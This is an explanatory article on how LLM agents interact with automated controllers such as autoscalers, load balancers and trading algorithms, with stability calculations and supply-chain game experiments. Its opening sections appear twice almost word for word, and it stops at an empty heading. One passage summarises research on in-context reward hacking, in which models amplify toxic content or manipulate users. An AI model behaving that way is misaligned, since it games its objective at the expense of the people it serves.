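# Feedback loops between LLM agents and existing automated controllers

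## How LLM agents and automated controllers affect each other

Programs other than LLM agents handle most of the minute-to-minute operation of large computing systems and financial markets. They add servers when a website gets busy, spread requests among those servers, resend requests that fail, and split large share orders into small ones. Engineers call such a program a controller. It measures a system, compares the measurement with a target, and acts to reduce the difference.

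LLM agents now work in the same systems as automated controllers. An LLM agent is a language model, the technology behind chatbots, that software runs in a loop so that it can observe, call tools and act over many steps. Agents send requests to these systems, change their settings, and trade in the same markets as the controllers. A controller reacts to an agent's action, and the agent then reacts to the controller's response, often within seconds. This creates a feedback loop, in which each action changes the measurement that determines the next action. Many such loops settle down, but some swing back and forth or grow out of control, which can happen even when neither program has a bug.

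### Controllers

A thermostat is the usual example of an automated controller. *Controllers*, a page in the documentation for Kubernetes, opens with it. Kubernetes is a widely used open-source system for running software across a cluster of machines. Someone sets a target temperature, or setpoint, and the thermostat measures the actual temperature and switches the heating on or off to bring the room closer to the target. A simple thermostat needs only the difference between the two temperatures, not a model of the weather or the building.

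An autoscaler does for computing capacity what the thermostat does for heat. The one in Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* runs every 15 seconds by default. It reads the average load on the running copies of a program, which Kubernetes calls replicas, and computes

$$\text{new replicas} = \left\lceil \text{current replicas} \times \frac{\text{measured load}}{\text{target load}} \right\rceil$$

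where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose four replicas are running at 90% of their processor allowance and the target is 60%. The formula gives 4 × 90/60 = 6, so the autoscaler starts two more. If demand holds steady, the same work spread over six replicas comes to 60% each, and the autoscaler stops there. It also does nothing while the ratio is within 0.1 of 1, so with a 60% target any reading between 54% and 66% leaves the number alone. This dead zone keeps small changes in the readings from moving the replica count up and down all the time, which Kubernetes calls thrashing or flapping.

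A load balancer divides incoming requests among servers. Common rules are round-robin (each server in turn) and least-connections (the server with the fewest open connections). Both keep sending traffic to a server that returns errors, as Chauhan and Pendyala note in *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (2026). A retry policy sets when and how often a client resends a failed request. A common policy doubles the wait after each failure and adds a random extra delay so that many clients don't retry at the same time.

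A software circuit breaker temporarily stops calls to a failing service. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes one that blocks calls when at least half of recent requests have failed, waits ten seconds, and then lets a single test request through. A rate limit caps how many requests a client may send in a given period. The service rejects the excess and often includes a waiting time in the rejection. A job scheduler queues tasks and starts them as capacity becomes free. It may rank them by priority, expected cost or age.

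In financial markets, the counterpart is the execution algorithm, which splits a large order into small ones to reduce the order's effect on the price. It sends them to market by a rule that may be based on time or trading volume. A large automated sell program was running during the flash crash of 2010.

Automated controllers affect one another even without an LLM. Kubernetes deliberately uses many small controllers, each responsible for one aspect of the cluster, and one controller can use the state that another reports as input. Labels on each object stop a controller from deleting what another created. But the controllers still share the same load, so when the autoscaler starts a server, the readings change for every controller that measures traffic. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a cluster may never reach a stable state, which is harmless as long as the controllers keep running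 and can make useful changes.

### How an LLM agent differs from a controller

An agent works in turns. Software sends the model a description of the situation and a list of tools. The model returns text, which may contain a tool call such as a command to run. The software runs the command, adds the result to the description, and calls the model again. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) describes a single agent request as alternating among a remote model, outside web services and tools on the local machine. An agent can act as a controller if its instructions contain a target and its tools include a measurement and something to adjust. It then measures, compares the result with the target, and makes an adjustment.

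LLM agents are slow. *Held While Waiting* (2026) reports a median of 4.23 seconds for a call to Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and 0.97 seconds for a call to a stand-in tool. Ten rounds of one model call and one tool call would take about 52 seconds, during which the Kubernetes autoscaler would run three times. The server count the agent first read may therefore be wrong by the time it acts. Deployed agents had shorter waits, so 52 seconds is probably high for a model of that size.

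Response time also varies. *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (Bian, Yan et al., 2025) reports how long models from five companies took to answer the same question, sent once an hour for five days in July 2025. Llama-3.1-405B, hosted by Together AI, took between 6.5 and 449.89 seconds, while Gemini-1.5-Pro's time hardly varied. The models are old, and OpenAI's paid priority tier already reduced both the average wait and the spread, so I would not assume these numbers hold in 2026.

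## How LLM agents and automated controllers affect each other

Programs other than LLM agents handle most of the minute-to-minute operation of large computing systems and financial markets. They add servers when a website gets busy, spread requests among those servers, resend failed requests, and split large share orders into small ones. Engineers call these programs controllers. A controller measures a system, compares the measurement with a target, and acts to reduce the difference.

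An LLM agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can observe, call tools and act over many steps. LLM agents now send requests to systems that automated controllers manage, change those systems' settings, and trade in the same markets as automated controllers. A controller reacts to what the agent did, and the agent then reacts to the controller's response, often within seconds. This is a feedback loop, in which an action changes the measurement that determines the next action. Many such loops settle down, but some swing back and forth or grow out of control, which can happen even when neither program has a bug.

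### Controllers

The usual example of an automated controller is a thermostat, which opens *Controllers*, a page in the Kubernetes documentation. (Kubernetes is a widely used open-source system for running software across a cluster of machines.) Someone sets a target temperature, or setpoint. The thermostat measures the actual temperature and switches the heating on or off to bring the room closer to the target. A simple thermostat needs only the difference between the two temperatures, not a model of the weather or the building.

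An autoscaler does for computing capacity what the thermostat does for heat. The one in Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* runs every 15 seconds by default. It reads the average load on the running copies of a program, which Kubernetes calls replicas, and computes

$$\text{new replicas} = \left\lceil \text{current replicas} \times \frac{\text{measured load}}{\text{target load}} \right\rceil$$

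where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose four replicas are running at 90% of their processor allowance and the target is 60%. The formula gives 4 × 90/60 = 6, so the autoscaler starts two more. If demand holds steady, the same work spread over six replicas comes to 60% each, and the autoscaler stops there. It also does nothing while the ratio is within 0.1 of 1, so with a 60% target any reading between 54% and 66% leaves the number alone. This dead zone keeps small changes in the readings from moving the replica count up and down all the time, which Kubernetes calls thrashing or flapping.

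A load balancer divides incoming requests among servers. Two common rules are round-robin (each server in turn) and least-connections (the server with the fewest open connections). Chauhan and Pendyala note in *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (2026) that both rules keep sending traffic to a server that answers with errors. A retry policy sets when and how often a client resends a failed request. A common policy doubles the wait after each failure and adds a random delay, so that many clients don't retry at the same time.

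In software, a circuit breaker temporarily stops calls to a failing service. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes one that stops calls when at least half of recent requests have failed, waits ten seconds, and then lets a single test request through. A rate limit caps how many requests a client may send in a given period. The service rejects the excess and often specifies how long the client should wait. A job scheduler queues tasks and starts them as capacity becomes free. It may rank them by priority, expected cost or age.

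In financial markets, the counterpart is the execution algorithm, which splits a large order into small ones so that the trade moves the price less. The algorithm may send these orders according to the time or the volume of trading. A large automated sell program was running during the flash crash of 2010.

Automated controllers affect one another even without an LLM agent. Kubernetes deliberately uses many small controllers, each managing one aspect of the cluster, and one controller may act on the state that another reports. Labels on each object keep a controller from deleting what another created, but they don't stop controllers from affecting each other through load. When the autoscaler starts a server, for example, the readings change for every controller that measures traffic. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a cluster may never reach a stable state, but this is harmless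 as long as the controllers keep running and can make useful changes.

### How an LLM agent differs from a controller

An agent works in turns. Software sends the model a description of the situation and a list of tools. The model returns text, which may contain a tool call such as a command to run. The software runs the command, adds the result to the description, and calls the model again. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) describes a single agent request as alternating among a remote model, outside web services and tools on the local machine. An agent can act as a controller if its instructions contain a target and its tools include a measurement and something to adjust. It then takes the measurement, compares it with the target, and makes an adjustment.

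LLM agents are slow to act. *Held While Waiting* (2026) reports a median of 4.23 seconds for a call to Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and 0.97 seconds for a call to a stand-in tool. At that pace, ten rounds of one model call and one tool call take about 52 seconds, during which the Kubernetes autoscaler runs three times. The server count the agent first read may be wrong by the time it acts. Deployed agents had shorter waits, so 52 seconds is probably high.

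Response time also varies. In *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?*, Bian, Yan and colleagues (2025) sent the same question to models from five companies once an hour for five days in July 2025. Llama-3.1-405B, hosted by Together AI, took between 6.5 and 449.89 seconds, while Gemini-1.5-Pro's response time hardly varied. The models are now old, and OpenAI's paid priority tier already reduced both the average wait and the spread, so these figures are a poor guide to 2026, but the likely cause is still relevant. Bian and colleagues suspect that requests queue for the provider's processors. If so, an agent slows down when many other customers are using the same provider, which could easily be during the incident it is supposed to fix.

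The autoscaler above changes only one number, whereas an agent with a command line can restart a service, edit a configuration file or delete a database. Operators can narrow the agent's range of actions with guardrails, which are fixed rules in code that block or limit an action before it takes effect.

Finally, an agent may respond differently to the same input. A language model produces probabilities for the next piece of text, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely text. Chauhan and Pendyala ran most of their models at temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0, with a fixed random seed to make the runs as repeatable as they could. They ran one family of models at a temperature close to zero, which made it effectively deterministic. The variation therefore depends partly on settings, but an agent's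 action still can't be worked out with simple arithmetic, as the autoscaler's response to a given reading can.

### Agents as load, operators and peers

An agent adds load when it sends requests to a system that controllers manage. On 15 April 2026, Agyemang and colleagues started 11 coding agents sharing one account with a model provider. Three failed because of dropped connections or a gateway error, although the provider had enough capacity to serve all 11 one after another. The team estimates that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented all three failures. Each failed agent had used about 45,000 tokens (the word fragments providers use to measure text), and that work was lost because an agent's calls depend on one another and it typically cannot resume after a failure partway through.

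The code-hosting site GitHub has the same kind of load on a far larger scale. In October 2025 it began a plan to increase capacity tenfold. By February 2026 it had concluded that it needed to design for thirty times its scale at the time, mainly because of agent-driven software development (GitHub, 2026). GitHub gave much the same explanation for its traffic growth in its May availability report (GitHub, 2026).

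An agent acts as an operator when it changes settings or capacity. In the experiment by Chauhan and Pendyala, a model removed error-prone servers from a load balancer's rotation, which reduced errors but left the remaining servers to handle all the traffic. The model's next readings therefore reflected both its own last action and whatever the load balancer had done since.

An agent is a peer when it trades or queues alongside other algorithms and controls none of them. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulates a market for one asset with LLM traders, a market maker and "noise traders", whose orders ignore what the asset is worth. At each step, the balance of buy and sell orders moves the price, and everyone then acts on the new price. The price alone links the traders' behavior. This coupling can be useful. In the simulation, the price followed the asset's underlying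 value more closely as LLM traders replaced noise traders.

One agent can have two of these roles at once. An agent that runs queries to find out why a database is slow is acting as an operator, but its queries also add to the load it is trying to reduce.

### Negative and positive feedback

Feedback is negative when the response opposes the change that caused it, and positive when the response adds to that change. The terms don't mean bad and good. An autoscaler provides negative feedback because it adds servers when the load per server rises, which reduces the load on each. Retries can provide positive feedback because clients resend requests that failed on an overloaded service, which adds to its load. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes both kinds in markets, where a price rise attracts trend-followers, whose buying pushes the price higher, while other traders sell in response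 and push it back down.

Negative feedback can still cause oscillation if the correction is too strong (high loop gain) or comes too late (long delay). The system overshoots its target, the controller corrects in the other direction, and the system overshoots again. Engineers call this flapping when the system switches between two discrete states, such as a server going in and out of service. Positive feedback can cause runaway, in which a change amplifies itself until it reaches a limit, such as a server running out of capacity or an automatic halt in trading.

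Whether feedback is positive or negative can matter as much as who is taking part. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025) compares people with LLM agents in laboratory markets with each kind of feedback. With negative feedback, people typically reached the equilibrium price within ten rounds, while with positive feedback their prices kept swinging around it. Both people and LLM agents followed trends in the positive-feedback markets and showed no clear sign of doing so in the negative-feedback ones. However, the LLM agents did not match people perfectly, and their behavior depended heavily on how much memory they had.

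### A model's loop with its own outputs

A language model can also be in a feedback loop without a controller, when its actions change its surroundings and the results become part of its next input. *Feedback Loops with LLMs Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of such loops. Reward hacking means doing well on a stated objective in a way that its designers did not want, and "in-context" means that this happens while the model is in use, without further training. The paper describes two mechanisms. In output-refinement, the model keeps revising what it produces, and in policy-refinement, it revises its way of acting. The paper's real-world examples are assistants that amplify false or toxic content and AI companions that influence people's behavior for the worse. In the experiments, both mechanisms grew stronger with more rounds of feedback,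 and neither better prompts nor larger models solved the problem.

In a loop between an LLM agent and an automated controller, the controller has its own target and timetable, so a fault can come from how the two programs interact. An agent and an autoscaler, for example, may each respond sensibly to their own readings and still keep undoing each other's work. Testing either one alone would miss this. Pan and colleagues (2024) could look for the fault in the behavior of one model, but some of their advice still applies. They recommend testing models over more feedback cycles and simulating several feedback loops, and an effect that builds up over many rounds will hardly show in a one-round test.

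### Kinds of evidence

Few experiments have tested a real language model acting on a real controller. Chauhan and Pendyala did so in 224 runs with 15 models on a working load balancer, but with artificial faults and at most nine servers. Agyemang and colleagues also used 11 real agents and lost some of them, but their controlled trials, with up to 50 agents, used scripted stand-ins that called an imitation of a provider's service. Those trials are better evidence about rate limits and retries than about how language models behave.

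Failures of older controllers are much better documented, and writers on agents often use them as examples. SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), an opinion piece by the Cisco executive Joe Vaccaro, starts with an imagined outage. One agent doubles a database's capacity, another starts consolidating the database because it now looks too big, a third reroutes traffic through it, and within two minutes the database is down. Vaccaro compares this with three real outages from 2025. In the Amazon Web Services outage, a delayed program overwrote a newer configuration with an older one just as a cleanup process was removing the older one.

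In that case, two programs together caused an outage even though each worked as designed. The case does not show how often LLM agents would do the same.

In its account of its problems, GitHub attributes the growth in load to agents and warns that at high scale "retries amplify traffic". But of the two incidents it describes, one was a fault in merging code and the other was an overload that GitHub attributed to a likely botnet attack.

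The rest is theory and simulation, some of it based on measured behavior. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) measured how often language models bought or sold after a given price change, then put agents with those probabilities into a simulated market that moves in one-second steps. The paper assumes how the other traders behave and how far a sale of a given size moves the price, so the number of agents it takes to cause a crash applies only to a market of that depth.

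## Why gain and delay make coupled loops unstable

The longer a correction takes to work, the weaker it must be for the loop to settle. For a simple loop, a few lines of algebra give the exact limit on the correction's strength and show why two controllers that each work well alone can fail when they correct the same error.

### One controller with a delay

Let $x(k)$ be the error at step $k$, for example how many servers a service is short of. A negative error means that it has too many. At each step the controller orders a correction equal to a fraction $K$ of the error. With no delay the correction takes effect by the next step, and $d$ counts any further steps it needs:

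$$x(k+1) = x(k) - K\,x(k-d)$$

$K$ is the gain. At $K = 0.6$ the controller corrects 60% of the error it measured.

Without a delay, the equation is $x(k+1) = (1-K)\,x(k)$, and the error shrinks if $K$ is between 0 and 2. If $K$ is between 1 and 2, the controller overshoots at every step, but by less each time.

With a delay, the controller keeps correcting an error that earlier corrections have already removed. To find the limit, try a solution of the form $x(k) = z^k$, where $z$ may be a complex number. Substituting it gives

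$$z^d(z-1) = -K$$

The values of $z$ that satisfy this are the characteristic roots. The error dies out if every root has a modulus (its distance from zero) below 1, and grows if any root has a modulus above 1. At the boundary a root has modulus exactly 1, so $z = e^{i\theta}$. Then $z-1$ has size $2\sin(\theta/2)$ and angle $\theta/2 + \pi/2$. For the left side to equal $-K$, its size must be $K$ and its angle must be $\pi$, so $d\theta + \theta/2 + \pi/2 = \pi$, or $\theta = \pi/(2d+1)$. Other angles also work but give larger values of $K$. The loop therefore settles when

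$$0 < K < 2\sin\frac{\pi}{2(2d+1)}$$

| Delay (steps) | Gain limit | Length of one swing at the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 2 steps |
| 1 | 1 | 6 steps |
| 2 | 0.62 | 10 steps |
| 3 | 0.45 | 14 steps |
| 10 | 0.15 | 42 steps |

A single step of delay halves the gain limit. For long delays the limit is close to $\pi/(2d+1)$, so doubling the delay roughly halves it. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, states that for a controller that acts continuously, the gain per second times the delay in seconds must stay below $\pi/2$.

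The Kubernetes autoscaler formula corrects the whole shortfall at once, which is a gain of 1. The service with four replicas at 90% load and a 60% target needs six. If every load reading were one step old, the autoscaler would go from 4 to 6, then read the old 90% again and go to 9. The replica count would repeat the sequence 4, 6, 9, 9, 6, 4 indefinitely, which is the six-step swing in the table. The formula multiplies the replica count, so the loop equation applies to the logarithm of that count. By default, Kubernetes waits before it removes replicas, which would break this cycle.

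### Two controllers on one shortfall

Suppose a service is 10 servers short and was also 10 short one step earlier. An autoscaler corrects the shortfall with gain $K = 0.6$ and delay $d = 1$. An LLM agent told to keep the service healthy reads the same shortfall and corrects it with the same gain and delay.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error with either one alone | 10 | 4 | −2 | −4.4 | −3.2 | −0.6 |
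| Error with both | 10 | −2 | −14 | −11.6 | 5.2 | 19.1 |

Each controller overshoots a little and settles when it runs alone, but their combined gain of 1.2 exceeds the stability limit of 1. By step 5, the service's server shortage is nearly double what it was at the start.

For $d = 1$ the characteristic equation is $z^2 - z + K = 0$. When $K$ is above 1/4, its roots are complex with modulus $\sqrt{K}$. The modulus is 0.77 with one controller, so the swings shrink by about 23% per step, and 1.10 with two, so they grow by about 10% per step.

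The gains add up because both programs read the same error and neither accounts for the other's correction. At this delay, the loop settles if the two gains sum to less than 1, so cutting both to 0.3 would reproduce the result in the first row of the table.

An agent will usually be slower than an autoscaler, and the longer delay lowers the gain at which the loop becomes unstable. With a delay of three steps, an agent working alone is stable at any gain up to 0.45. Alongside the same autoscaler ($K = 0.6$, $d = 1$), the agent's limit drops to about 0.33.

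### Runaway and the small-gain condition

Both controllers in that example provide negative feedback. Under positive feedback the arithmetic is different. If a disturbance of size 1 comes back around the loop as $g$, then $g$ comes back as $g^2$, and the total is

$$1 + g + g^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-g} \quad \text{for } 0 \le g < 1$$

A loop gain of 0.5 doubles the disturbance, and a loop gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. Above 1, the loop runs away: each round is larger than the last, and the total grows without limit.

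An agent and an autoscaler can form an unstable loop. Suppose an agent sends traffic to whichever region has spare capacity, and each region's autoscaler adds capacity as traffic rises. Traffic in one region rises by 10%, the autoscaler adds 10% more capacity, and the agent responds by sending 5% more traffic. The next increases are 2.5% and 1.25%, and traffic levels off 20% above where it began. But if the agent sends 12% more traffic for every 10% of new capacity, the increases grow to 12%, 14.4%, 17.3% and so on, until the region runs out of servers to add or there is no traffic left to move from other regions.

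The gains multiply here, because the output of one program is the input of the other. Control theory has a general test for such pairs, the small-gain condition. Take two systems that are each stable alone, and let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the largest factors by which they can magnify an input. The connected loop is stable if

$$g_1 g_2 < 1$$

This test is valid however long the delays are, because delaying a signal doesn't make it larger. That makes it attractive for LLM agents, whose response times vary widely. But the test is very cautious. Many working negative-feedback loops have a loop gain far above 1, so a pair that fails the test may still be stable. The test also requires a number for the agent's strongest possible reaction, which can't be determined from a prompt. A guardrail that caps every change the agent makes in proportion to the measured change would provide that number.

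### Fast and slow loops

Another way to keep two loops from interfering is to run them at very different speeds, which engineers call time-scale separation. If the fast loop settles before the slow one acts again, the slow loop never measures a correction that is still in progress.

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of language models in networked and physical control systems, bases its whole scheme on separating slow control from fast control. The model acts as a slow supervisor that sets targets, limits or modes every few seconds or minutes. Under it, a conventional controller with a proven stability guarantee runs every few milliseconds and keeps the latest settings until new ones arrive. The guarantees get weaker as the model controls the system more directly. If a model writes control code offline, engineers can fully verify the code before installing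 it, but a model that directly drives a robot has almost no formal guarantee.

Robots and power converters have control loops that run in milliseconds, so a model that takes seconds to respond is slow enough to avoid interfering with them. Cloud autoscalers are slower. The single controller above needs about 12 steps for its swings to shrink to 5% of their starting size, which takes three minutes at the Kubernetes default of 15 seconds per step. An agent that makes ten model calls in 52 seconds would act on out-of-date readings before the autoscaler had settled. Making the agent wait a few minutes between changes would give the autoscaler time to settle, but the agent would respond more slowly to problems the autoscaler can't handle.

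### Switching between stable regimes

Some agents choose among ready-made strategies, such as two routing policies, instead of adjusting a number. Switching among strategies can make the loop unstable even if each strategy is stable on its own.

Suppose a system has two errors, $p$ and $q$. Policy A halves both errors at each step but also adds twice the old $q$ to $p$. Policy B halves both but adds twice the old $p$ to $q$. Under either policy alone, both errors eventually vanish. But if the policies alternate every step, starting with A at (1, 1), the errors go to (2.5, 0.5), (1.25, 5.25), (11.1, 2.6) and (5.6, 23.6). Each policy temporarily enlarges one error while reducing the other, and the next policy takes over while that error is still large and adds twice its value to the other. If each policy instead runs for five steps before the switch, the errors shrink.

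Hespanha and Morse proved the general result in 1999. As Goujon summarizes it, a system whose regimes are all stable by a common margin remains stable if its average stay in each regime, called the dwell time, is long enough. Switching too often can destabilize the system.

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, apply this to an AI agent that may switch controllers while the system runs. Suppose the error decays at rate $\gamma$ within a regime, and each switch multiplies the measure of error by at most $\nu$. Over an average stay of $\tau_a$ seconds, the decay outweighs the jump if

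$$\nu e^{-\gamma \tau_a} < 1, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \tau_a > \frac{\ln \nu}{\gamma}$$

In the simulated system, $\gamma = 0.609$ and $\nu = 2.2$, so the minimum is 1.3 seconds. The simulation became unstable close to that value.

Delay and adaptation (an agent changing a controller's parameters as it goes) use up the same margin. Eslami and Yu write what remains as

$$\lambda = \gamma - L\rho - \beta\bar{\tau} - \frac{\ln \nu}{\tau_a}$$

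where $\rho$ is the speed of adaptation, $\bar{\tau}$ is the total delay, and $L$ and $\beta$ measure how sensitive the system is to each. They prove that the system settles if $\lambda$ is positive. In one simulation the agent adapted slowly, switched every four seconds and had a delay of 0.03 seconds, which left a margin of +0.217, and the system settled. In the other it adapted fast, switched every 0.4 seconds and had a delay of 0.2 seconds. The margin was −4.662 and the system diverged.

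This comparison is less informative than it looks, because in the second simulation adaptation alone contributed 2.8 and switching alone 1.97, against a limit of 0.609. The formula is more useful for moderate values. With Eslami and Yu's constants, an adaptation speed of 0.25, a delay of 0.1 seconds and a switch every four seconds would each stay within the limit alone, but together they would exceed it by 0.04. The system could still be stable, but the theorem would no longer guarantee it. Eslami and Yu point out that if different agents control the adaptation and the switching, none of them can check the total alone.

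Hysteresis is the usual way to enforce a dwell time. A controller with hysteresis switches one way when some score rises above $+h$ and switches back only when it falls below $-h$. If the score can change by at most $M$ per second, at least $2h/M$ seconds must pass between switches. However, a wide band also delays necessary switches. In Goujon's example with eight regimes, a new regime must look 10% better before the controller adopts it, which gives a dwell time of about 12 seconds. With the other constants unchanged, a dwell time of five minutes would require a threshold of about 1,000%.

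Nothing similar limits how quickly a language model's recommendations can change, and it may recommend opposite actions when given the same reading twice. The hysteresis therefore has to be in code that acts on a measured quantity, rather than in a prompt that asks the model to avoid frequent changes.

### Delay and gain in an LLM agent

The delay in an LLM agent's loop includes the time the model takes to answer, which grows with longer reasoning, as well as tool calls, stale metrics and the time the system needs to carry out the change. Eslami and Yu add up all such delays. With a total delay of 52 seconds, the continuous limit allows an agent to correct about 3% of the error per second. If longer reasoning doubles the total delay, the limit falls to about 1.5% per second. Longer reasoning can still be worthwhile if it improves the answer enough to make up for the delay, but in a fast-moving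 incident it may not be.

An agent that takes one action and waits for its full effect before measuring again has no extra delay, counted in its own steps. It could take an hour to respond and still settle with any gain below 2, provided nothing else changes in the meantime. The agent can overcorrect when the effect takes longer than it waits, as with servers that need minutes to start, or when another controller acts while the model is generating its answer. For example, an agent sees that 10 servers are missing, the autoscaler adds 10 while the model generates its answer, and the agent then adds 10 more.

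Gain depends on how much the agent changes per reading. Suppose a model plans ten changes, each meant to remove 20% of the error, and the software runs all ten before it measures again. All ten are based on the same reading, so their gains add up to 2, which is the stability limit even with no delay. Measuring after every change would keep the gain at 0.2.

A position paper by Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, describes the inside of an agent as a feedback loop too. The harness is the software that runs the model in its loop. In the paper's account the harness is the controller, and the model is a random policy that sees only what the harness shows it. The paper defines control lag as

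$$\tau = t_c - t_d$$

where $t_d$ is the step at which the harness detects a fault, such as a failed tool call, and $t_c$ is the step at which a corrective signal reaches the model. If the harness detects a failure at step 12 and the model learns of it at step 15, the model acts for three steps on a false picture.

Control lag covers only part of the delay in a control loop. It counts steps, which can each take one second or several minutes, and it starts at detection, so a fault that the harness notices late can have a control lag of zero. Zhang and colleagues did not measure control lag. They compared three models under three harnesses on 100 coding tasks. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 percentage points, while changing the model under a fixed harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. The better harnesses recovered from faults faster, but they also compressed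 the context and checked outputs, so the higher scores can't be credited to a shorter lag.

Their definition of stability also differs from the usual one in requiring that the expected distance to the goal never increase. If distance means the size of the error, the well-behaved controller above fails this test, since its error goes from −2 to −4.4 before it settles.

### Corrections already on the way

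A controller can tolerate a long delay if it subtracts the corrections still on the way before ordering another. Let $y(k)$ be the error that will remain once everything already ordered has arrived. If the controller orders $K\,y(k)$, then $y(k+1) = (1-K)\,y(k)$, so the gain limit is again 2, whatever the delay.

In the example with 10 missing servers, one such controller reduces the error from 10 to 4, then 1.6, then 0.6, with no overshoot. With two controllers that each count all the orders both have placed, the error goes from 10 to −2, 0.4 and −0.1. If each counts only its own orders, the error goes from 10 to −2, −6.8, −1.5, 3.5 and 2.3. It still settles, but takes longer.

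*Distributed Schedulers and Control Planes*, a lesson on autoscaling, gives a hypothetical example of a controller that doesn't account for replicas it has requested but that aren't ready yet. The controller scales a service from 4 replicas to 12. Thirty seconds later, only 6 are ready and latency is still high, so it raises the target to 24. Once all 24 have started, load per replica is low, so it cuts the number to 5 just before traffic rises again.

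People make the same mistake in the Beer Game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much to order from the next company up the chain, and deliveries take weeks. Small changes in customer demand become large swings in orders at the factory, a pattern known as the bullwhip effect. Researchers have now run the game with LLM agents, and those experiments are the most direct measurements of how language models behave in a delayed loop.

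*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) cites earlier work in which LLM agents, like people, did not fully account for orders already on the way. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the instability they measured to the same error and to overreaction to backlogs. They ran the 25-week game 30 times with the small model Qwen-3 4B in all four roles, keeping customer demand and prompts identical. The retailer's orders hardly varied between runs, but the distributor's and factory's orders varied a lot, and increasingly so in later weeks. Small random differences in early orders changed the stock levels that later decisions depended on.

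To reduce variation from random word choice, the team had the model answer 10 or 100 times for each decision and used the most common answer, but the runs still differed widely. Majority voting removes random variation in a model's decisions, but it can't give the model a good decision rule. A fixed budget, which blocked orders an agent could not afford, worked better. It cut total costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3% for Qwen-3 4B, whose costs were already much lower. Without any help, Qwen-3 4B had costs 77% below those of student teams, although its worst run cost almost 80% more than its average run.

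*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tested three newer small models in a similar four-company chain where an order takes three periods to arrive. At the retailer, the variance of the LLM agents' orders was 7 to 25 times the variance of customer demand. The ratio was 6 to 7 for a standard scripted ordering rule and 1 for a script that passed on each order it received. So a very simple program could avoid the swings despite the delay.

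Amar's explanation differs from that of Long and colleagues. The agents mentioned goods in transit in their written reasons, but two of the three models ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions and then ordered in large lots. In control terms, they waited and then corrected with a high gain. A model's stated reasons are weak evidence of what drove its order, so they don't show whether it counted the goods in transit. But the data clearly show long runs of zero orders, which would cause swings either way.

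The exact ratios are not very reliable. When Amar reran games with the same model, settings and customer demand, one supplier's ratio went from 8 to 134. The games used only three demand sequences of 12 periods each. A large ratio also doesn't prove instability, since the scripted rule amplified demand too, and 12 periods are too few to tell a steady oscillation from a growing one.

These agents mostly dealt with one another. *EnterpriseBench* (2026) is closer to an agent working among automated controllers, because one LLM agent plays a single role and fixed formulas control the rest. Each formula sets the order to the expected demand plus a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between target and actual stock, plus a term for unfilled orders. With steady demand, no unfilled orders and a supplier that never runs out, this is the delayed loop from the start of this section, with $K = \alpha$. Information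 takes one week to arrive and shipments take two. Even before the LLM agent does anything, the largest safe $\alpha$ is therefore 0.45 or 0.62, depending on when in the week a company counts its stock.

### Proofs for loops that contain a language model

Du and Chan found almost no formal stability proofs for control loops that contain a language model. They offer a template for treating the model's faults as familiar ones: response time as delay, a failed call as a lost message, and a wrong answer as a disturbance. If the loop without the model's errors keeps the effect of any bounded disturbance bounded (input-to-state stability), and the model's errors are bounded, then the final error is bounded too.

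Here is how that works for a controller with no delay and $K = 0.6$. If every correction may be wrong by up to 3 servers, then

$$|x(k+1)| \le 0.4\,|x(k)| + 3$$

and the error ends up within $3/0.6 = 5$ servers of the target. The calculation depends entirely on the 3. Du and Chan call their template a design aid and not a theorem because nobody has such a bound for language models in general. An agent that deletes a database has made an error far outside any sensible one. A guardrail in code can impose the bound, and the mathematics then applies to the agent and guardrail together.

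The effect of a lost message also depends on the surrounding software. In Du and Chan's template, a failed call leaves the previous setting in place. In Amar's first round of games, the software treated a failed call as an order of zero, so an ordinary rate limit could send a false signal up the whole chain. Some models in the load-balancer experiment missed their control deadlines, so a designer also has to decide how the software handles a late answer.

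The theorems by Eslami and Yu cover agents that adapt, switch and respond late, but their simulations contained no language model, and Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the constants in the theorems may be hard to verify for one. The linear limits in this section are also hard to verify for an agent, because it has no fixed gain $K$. It may ignore a shortfall of 3 servers and react strongly to one of 10, so a test with small disturbances would greatly underestimate its gain. Real systems also run out of servers or money, so growing swings eventually stop growing and continue steadily between two extremes.

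Random variation in an agent's gain can make the average squared error grow even when the average gain is below the stability limit. Suppose an agent with no delay uses a gain of 0.5 half the time and 2.5 the other half, so its average gain is 1.5 and the limit is 2. Each step multiplies the error by either 0.5 or −1.5. The typical run settles because $0.5 \times 1.5$ is less than 1. But the average squared error grows by 25% per step, because a few runs draw the high gain many times in a row and develop very large errors. A handful of test runs probably wouldn't include one of these.

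An engineer can disturb a test system by a known amount and measure how strongly and how late the agent responds, repeat this many times with small and large disturbances, and set limits well below the calculated ones. A new version of the model can change both the gain and the delay, so the engineer then has to repeat the measurements.

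## LLM agents steering a load balancer

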